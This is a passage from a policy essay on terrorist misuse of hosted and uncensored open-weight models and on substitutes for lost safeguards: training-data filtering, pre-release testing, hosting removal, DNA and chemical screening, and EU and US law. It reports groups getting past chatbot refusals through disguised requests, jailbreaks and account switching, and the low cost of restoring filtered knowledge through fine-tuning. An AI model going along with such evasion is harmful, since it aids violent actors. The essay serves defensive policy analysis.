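The cases with published details involve hosted chatbots. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In a Hudson Institute analysis of the Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke describe an 18-year-old whom Austrian police arrested in April 2025 on suspicion of planning attacks in Vienna. Investigators found ChatGPT conversations full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot.

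The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they said both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a chatbot refused a request, they could disguise its purpose, use jailbreaks or switch between several accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

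This weakens the idea that terrorists need uncensored local models. An organised group with a strong reason to avoid surveillance apparently found ordinary chatbots useful enough, and worked around their safeguards. This may not have been hard, since three in five of the more than 130 models in a newer Tech Against Terrorism test failed it (CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). The interviews depend on former members' memories and can't show how much the advice improved any attack.

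Evidence of terrorists using uncensored models is thin. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a New York skyscraper (WYSU). The claim may be a boast, and even if it is true, the person may have used a model on somebody else's server. There is no public sign that a plot followed.

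Broekaert and Clarke cite two analysts who suggest that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, may already use open-source AI to modify drones. The analysts inferred this from what the drones can do, and Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence before they accept it. Software that helps a drone navigate also need not be a language model, uncensored or otherwise.

### What a lack of known cases can show

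*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that open-weight models allow misuse that nobody can monitor. When a suspect has used a local model, the police have no company to ask for the conversations. Known cases will therefore overrepresent hosted models, even if plotters use local ones just as often.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 people a year use a local model to plan violence, and each has a 5% chance of becoming a public case in which someone identifies the model. The chance of seeing no cases at all in a year is

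0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

Someone who began the year thinking it equally likely that there were 20 such people or none should now put the chance of 20 at

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 1) = 0.26.

That is lower than 50%, but hardly reassuring. If each person instead had a 30% chance of becoming a public case, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so a year without one would practically rule out the 20 plotters. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery for local models, but it is surely lower than for hosted ones.

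Experience with hosted models supports this caution. Before Juelich's interviews, researchers had relied mostly on members' forum and Telegram posts to infer how groups like Boko Haram used AI (MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)). The interviews suggest that the usual view of jihadists as slow to take up AI and using it mainly for propaganda was badly wrong, even though the companies running the chatbots could in principle have seen the conversations.

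No widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has appeared yet, according to the Centre for Future Generations. This is good evidence that uncensored models haven't yet led to attacks that killed thousands, because people would notice such an attack whichever model the attackers had used. The Centre therefore goes slightly too far when it warns against mistaking the lack of such misuse for evidence of safety. It is only weak evidence, though, about failed plans, small crimes and projects still under way. It is also weak evidence about the near future, because the models people can run at home keep improving.

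Cases involving hosted models show that some people want help with violence, but not that they would switch to a local model if a company refused them. Many would not; they may lack the hardware or patience, or may never have heard of local models, and hosted models are usually better. Even Islamic State supporters who worry about surveillance don't always think of using a local model. In June 2025, a magazine of the group's Afghan branch discussed the privacy risks of chatbots and cautiously recommended a hosted one whose maker promises not to collect personal data (Broekaert and Clarke).

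Other people clearly would switch. The operators of the biology platform that Anthropic banned soon sent their requests to more permissive models. Other plotters also learn to avoid ChatGPT each time prosecutors read out a defendant's ChatGPT history at trial. The known cases aren't enough to determine which effect is larger, and the answer may change as hosts become stricter and local models improve.

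### Traces of local use

Local use is hard to detect, but it leaves traces. Model files take up gigabytes, and many chat programs save conversations on the user's disk, so police who seize a computer may find both. Plotters can delete or encrypt these files, but some make mistakes. Accomplices and former members of a group can also reveal local use. Juelich's method did not depend on any company's logs, so it would have worked equally well if Boko Haram had used local models.

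Court records could make such findings public, but slowly. The software that made uncensored models much easier to produce came out in November 2025, and a case involving it may not reach trial until 2027 or later. Prosecutors also have little reason to establish whether a model was altered if a confession and a receipt for chemicals are enough to convict the defendant. Police could routinely record which model a suspect used, where it ran and whether its refusals had been removed. Incident trackers could then publish separate figures for uncensored models.

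Sharing sites may have records of which accounts downloaded a model, but those records don't show what anyone asked the model. Forum posts show what some users intend, but only those careless or boastful enough to write about it.

Checking every computer that police seize in terrorism cases, including cases where nobody suspects AI, would be more informative. If examiners checked 300 suspects' computers and found no uncensored model, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such suspects had one (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05), provided no suspect had hidden or deleted one. No such study seems to have been published. Such a study would still miss anyone the police never caught, and a private model may make some plotters harder to catch.

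## What could take the place of the lost safeguards

Nobody can add monitoring to a model running on a private computer, so any substitute has to work somewhere else. Developers can change what a model learns before they publish it, or decide not to publish it. Websites can stop offering altered copies. Suppliers of DNA and chemicals can turn away suspicious customers, whichever model they used.

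### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Stripping out the model's refusals then reveals less. Unlike a classifier, this safeguard stays in place when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the models, they listed telltale terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects and flagged any training document containing at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total. In the last stage of training, a milder filter used a classifier to put back flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much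 computing as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of a biology test that gave no answer options. They also did worse than an unfiltered model on a multiple-choice version, though some methods that developers apply after training lowered that score further. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. But they had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and Casper and colleagues note that the filter discarded many harmless documents. The difference might be noticeable to a hospital toxicologist, though probably not to a programmer.

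The researchers then trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models learned some of it, but after 10,000 steps of training they were still well below the unfiltered model. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after ordinary training usually fail within several hundred steps.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing this safeguard at under $100. That covers one training run like those in the experiment, which only partly reversed it, so a full reversal might cost more. The data would probably cost more than the computing. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. Someone restoring dangerous knowledge would also have to find suitable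 text and judge which of it was sound, and people who can do that need a model's help least.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt, because they could use facts there that they had not learned in training. Many local models can use a search engine or a folder of documents, so it is ordinary for them to receive text this way. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, made the models much worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood every kind of tampering the researchers tried.

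In 2025, the researchers thought this weakness mattered little, because a person who could find the right text would hardly need a model. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. He writes on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". He already knew how to program, yet AI agents that run his experiments now help him enormously. The laboratory trial of beginners also supports his new view, because many participants used the wrong pieces of DNA even though they could search the whole internet.

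### Making the gap harder to fill

More recently, researchers have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the text they had removed. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only with filtering did. Their smallest model needed only 3 times as much, so the method seems to work better on larger models.

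However, even with a 20-fold increase, catching up took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in the original training. On medical questions, the advantage over a more selective kind of filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest runs. Biology, the subject closest to medicine, suffered more than general knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with proteins instead of words, which developers usually release as open weights. They trained some of these models without viral proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins only 36% as much with this filtering as without it, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore worked, and it worked better in larger models. But the researchers could restore the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest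 model, which had 3 billion weights. Two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, rely on this kind of filtering.

The cost of restoring the ability rose faster than model size. If that trend continued, restoring it in a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This estimate extends a trend from small protein models a long way, but it shows why size matters so much, since hardly anyone would be deterred by a cost of $80 but many people acting alone would be deterred by $10,000.

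### What developers have filtered so far

Several large developers filter their training text, but they often don't say how much they removed. Casper and colleagues report that one filter had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude from the research so far that filtering can create a lasting gap in a model's knowledge if it removes a whole field of science, but not if it removes only a niche topic. This is a difficulty for anyone who, like SecureBio, wants to secure only a small part of biology, because a narrow filter may be the least durable kind.

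In the most important recent example, Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). In the company's tests on recently disclosed software flaws, the released version could exploit 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

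The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score would have risen by 57.2 points without filtering but rose by 47.7 with it, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a hacker who found the filtered Kimi too weak could download a slightly better model for free.

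Moonshot AI may have started removing security material from its training data too late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed the material from the later stages of training, by which time K3 had already learned a great deal. Hacking is also harder than virology to separate from useful knowledge. Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack, and much of that ability came from general programming data.

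O'Brien suggests that one could accuse Moonshot of using filtering to look safer than it is. That seems a little harsh, since few developers publish any comparison with and without filtering, and we know from Moonshot's own figures how small the effect was.

### Why the protection weakens, and whom it still stops

A published model stays the same while methods of tampering with it improve. If restoring the missing knowledge cost $40,000 on the day of release and the cost halved every year, it would be $5,000 after three years. AI agents can also increasingly do the engineering for people who couldn't do it themselves. And one capable team can restore the knowledge and publish the resulting model for everyone else, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed.

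Better reasoning could weaken filtering too. A reader of O'Brien's original announcement objected that a clever enough model might work out the missing facts from ordinary science. Experiments so far suggest otherwise, since filtering and suppression both worked better in larger models. But no model in those experiments had more than 3 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Casper and colleagues accept that people can undo any safeguard with enough data and further training, so a developer can only hope to make tampering "sufficiently onerous". That is still worth doing, because most people who publish uncensored models only want a model that doesn't refuse, which automated software now gives them. Few have reason to collect specialist texts on pathogens. If developers filtered such texts out of the training data well, most uncensored copies would answer every question but contain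 little information on the most dangerous subjects. A teenager acting on impulse would probably use one of those copies. An organised group could pay for something better, but it would need time and expertise, and somebody might notice at each extra step.

People who want to keep a barrier have the most reason to support filtering, because it still works after a model's refusals are removed. Sophie Kim writes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that ideally such safeguards would become strong enough to make her proposed restrictions unnecessary. Developers who test each release should also like filtering, since it would let them publish more models. Sceptics who think models add little to the danger could accept a narrow filter but would see little need for it. Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what models may output, and would presumably object even more to those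 companies deciding what knowledge models may contain.

### Deciding which models to release

Developers can use tests before release to decide whether to publish a model's weights, publish only a smaller version, or wait until other defences improve. The decision depends on who might misuse the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before running any tests, developers should describe the likely attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

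A beginner with only a gaming computer couldn't run Kimi K3, so a trial with beginners would reveal little about the danger of publishing it. A trained biologist with a few thousand dollars could rent servers to run it, and might also benefit more from the model. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. A developer who chooses among these attackers only after seeing the results could pick whichever one makes the model look safe. Zhang's proposal would prevent this by fixing the choice in advance, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial begins.

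Tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 (quoted in Zhang). That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately funded state weapons programme. A rule that demanded proof of safety would therefore block almost every strong model, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how much doubt to accept.

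Casper and colleagues, like Thinking Machines, suggest releasing models in stages. A period of monitored access would probably catch common kinds of misuse, but a careful attacker could wait for the weights to be released.

A government can also test a model without having any power over its release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between the launch and the release of the weights, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights. That may have been reasonable, since K3 trailed the best hosted models, but Britain and the United States could not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, even if the test results had been worse.

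People who would judge each release separately mainly want models to be tested. Sceptics such as Kapoor and colleagues also have reason to support testing, because it could show that a model adds little danger. People who want to keep a barrier would also want a fixed limit on danger, because if each model is only compared with earlier ones, the danger can rise a little with every release.

### What sharing sites and cloud companies can remove

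Hugging Face can delete an uncensored model, close the account that posted it, or make users apply for access. Because copies survive a deletion, removal works best before others have reposted the model. It makes sense to start with models whose creators advertise them for crime, since honest users lose little from their removal.

Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, because few people own a computer that can run them. They could check the models they offer and refuse to offer altered copies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that they currently check very little. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model before hosting it. Its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones.

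A customer can rent an empty server from a cloud company and install any model on it. The company would have to inspect private files or activity to find out which model was running, and many honest businesses would rightly object. It could instead check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing, which would at least give the police a name to investigate. Neither measure would affect a small model run on a gaming computer.

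Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats mistakes by distributors, developers and governments as possible contributors to an AI-enabled terrorist attack. People who want a barrier would therefore expect hosting sites to remove uncensored models, even if this only deters casual users. Sceptics would worry that security testers and writers would lose models they use lawfully. Those who favour testing each release would see removal as a poor substitute for making the right decision before publication.

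### Checking who buys DNA and chemicals

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to buy DNA. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. They also check who the customer is, and a specialist reviews suspicious orders. These checks are the same whether the customer got the idea from ChatGPT, an uncensored model or a textbook.

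A supplier can also update its screening software when someone finds a weakness, which a developer can't do for a downloaded model. It will need to do this often, since GPT-5.6 Sol could already get past one screening program.

The biggest gap is that not every DNA supplier screens its orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have followed a common protocol since 2009, but membership is voluntary. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers, and a 2025 executive order called for its revision or replacement. The European Commission proposed mandatory checks in December 2025. Suppliers also see only their own orders, and some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA.

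Screening doesn't help if somebody already has a dangerous organism. Kim describes an illegal laboratory that police and the FBI raided in a Las Vegas house in January 2026. The person who ran it had run another in Reedley, California, where officials found thousands of vials three years earlier, some possibly containing dangerous pathogens. The authorities had known about possible Las Vegas connections since 2023, but they found the second laboratory only after a separate tip. Better oversight of private laboratories would close this gap, which is unrelated to AI.

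Controls on chemicals work similarly. Since 2021, EU rules have barred members of the public from buying certain ingredients of explosives above set concentrations, unless their country gives them a licence. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy or own certain poisons. A poisoner who got instructions from an uncensored model would still face these controls when buying the poison. The controls don't affect a hospital toxicologist who only wants to recognise the symptoms, because the toxicologist doesn't need to buy anything.

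These controls depend on sellers noticing something odd and on the authorities following it up. The Norwegian ultranationalist whom Brent and McKelvey studied had registered a farm business, which gave him an innocent reason to buy fertiliser. Norwegian customs passed his name to the security police over a small purchase of chemicals months before his attack in 2011, but no action followed. The United States has relied more on voluntary reporting by shops, and Congress let the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse in 2023. Many poisons are also ordinary medicines or household products, which no government could keep from the public.

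All three views give good reasons to improve these checks. Sceptics such as Glazzard and colleagues think the practical difficulty of making a weapon is what protects people, and controls on materials preserve that difficulty. Greenblatt, who fears the release of very capable models, expects much better DNA screening to reduce the risk. Developers who test each release could publish more models safely if attackers found it harder to act on the models' answers. The burden falls mainly on suppliers and on honest customers whose orders take longer. Hackers need no such materials, so the nearest equivalent protection against them is installing software updates quickly.

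### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does not ban open-weight models. It exempts those with a free and open licence from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk if they are equally capable.

The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and reduce any serious risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU. They took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can impose fines and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

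Some of these duties make little sense once anyone can download the weights. Protecting a model against theft is pointless if its developer gives it away, and withdrawing it leaves existing copies in use. Duties that apply before release remain useful, especially if evaluators test a version without refusals. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU's network of evaluators to develop methods specifically for open-weight models. Otherwise, it warns, hosted models could face strict checks while equally capable open-weight models get very little scrutiny.

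People who make uncensored copies mostly fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The guidelines are sensible for a small firm that adapts a model to its own needs, but they leave the original developer as the only party regulators can realistically hold responsible.

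### What US policy requires

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test an open-weight model or get permission before publishing it. Federal policy has generally encouraged such releases. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to watch for growing risks instead of restricting open weights, and the July 2025 AI Action Plan urged support for open models. The government has used export controls against a hosted model, Anthropic's Fable 5, but it is less clear how those controls could restrict weights that anyone can already download, because US export rules have generally not covered public material.

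California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report on each new frontier model, including open-weight ones. But a company can describe a risk, release the model anyway, and still comply. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly required transparency about weapons and hacking risks without prescribing particular safeguards.

Just Security's article proposes stronger federal action against Chinese models. CAISI would test them quickly and publish the results, which the article estimates would cost about $60 million a year. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, could then write standards. It can't make them binding, but cloud companies could adopt them and federal agencies could write them into contracts. The Commerce Department could go further and bar American companies from hosting particular models. It has already used the same powers against Kaspersky's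 antivirus software and Chinese technology in cars.

Public testing is a good idea, but some of the proposed standards wouldn't address uncensored models. They would measure how easily people can jailbreak a model and how closely it follows the Chinese government's line. A model could pass both tests and still give dangerous answers once someone removed its refusals. The article's larger aim is to weaken China's AI industry, which is separate from preventing misuse.

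People who want a barrier would favour binding rules, since a developer can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival releases something stronger. People who want each release tested can support the European duties for the same reason, as long as a model can still pass. Many sceptics would see the rules as a burden with little benefit, and some would add that the rules favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators.

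### Models published abroad or already downloaded

| Measure | Can it reach models published abroad? | Can it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering and suppression | Only if the foreign developer uses them | No |
| Tests before release | Yes, but the testers may be unable to stop publication | No |
| Removal by a sharing site | Yes, on that site | No |
| A national ban on hosting | Yes, for companies under that country's law | Not on private computers |
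| The EU's duties for developers | Yes, if the developer offers the model in the EU | No |
| DNA screening and chemical controls | Yes, wherever suppliers apply them | Yes |

The best open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government is in the strongest position to stop their release. In October 2026, it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware and restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws, according to Baptista. If read broadly, the draft might cover some general-purpose models, since the best of them can now do both. But China would be restricting what foreigners receive, and its reasons might have more to do with protecting its own systems and keeping an advantage than with safety elsewhere.

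American and European rules for domestic developers can do little while Chinese companies publish open-weight models that are as good or better. These rules would matter more if China adopted similar limits, or if American and European companies released better open-weight models than Chinese companies do. Until then, strict national rules might mainly push users towards foreign models.

Models that people have already downloaded will not keep up with new ones by themselves. Their owners can give them better tools and train them further, but this takes effort and skill. So limits on future releases could still prevent a good deal of harm, particularly in biology, where even the best current models may not give a beginner enough help.
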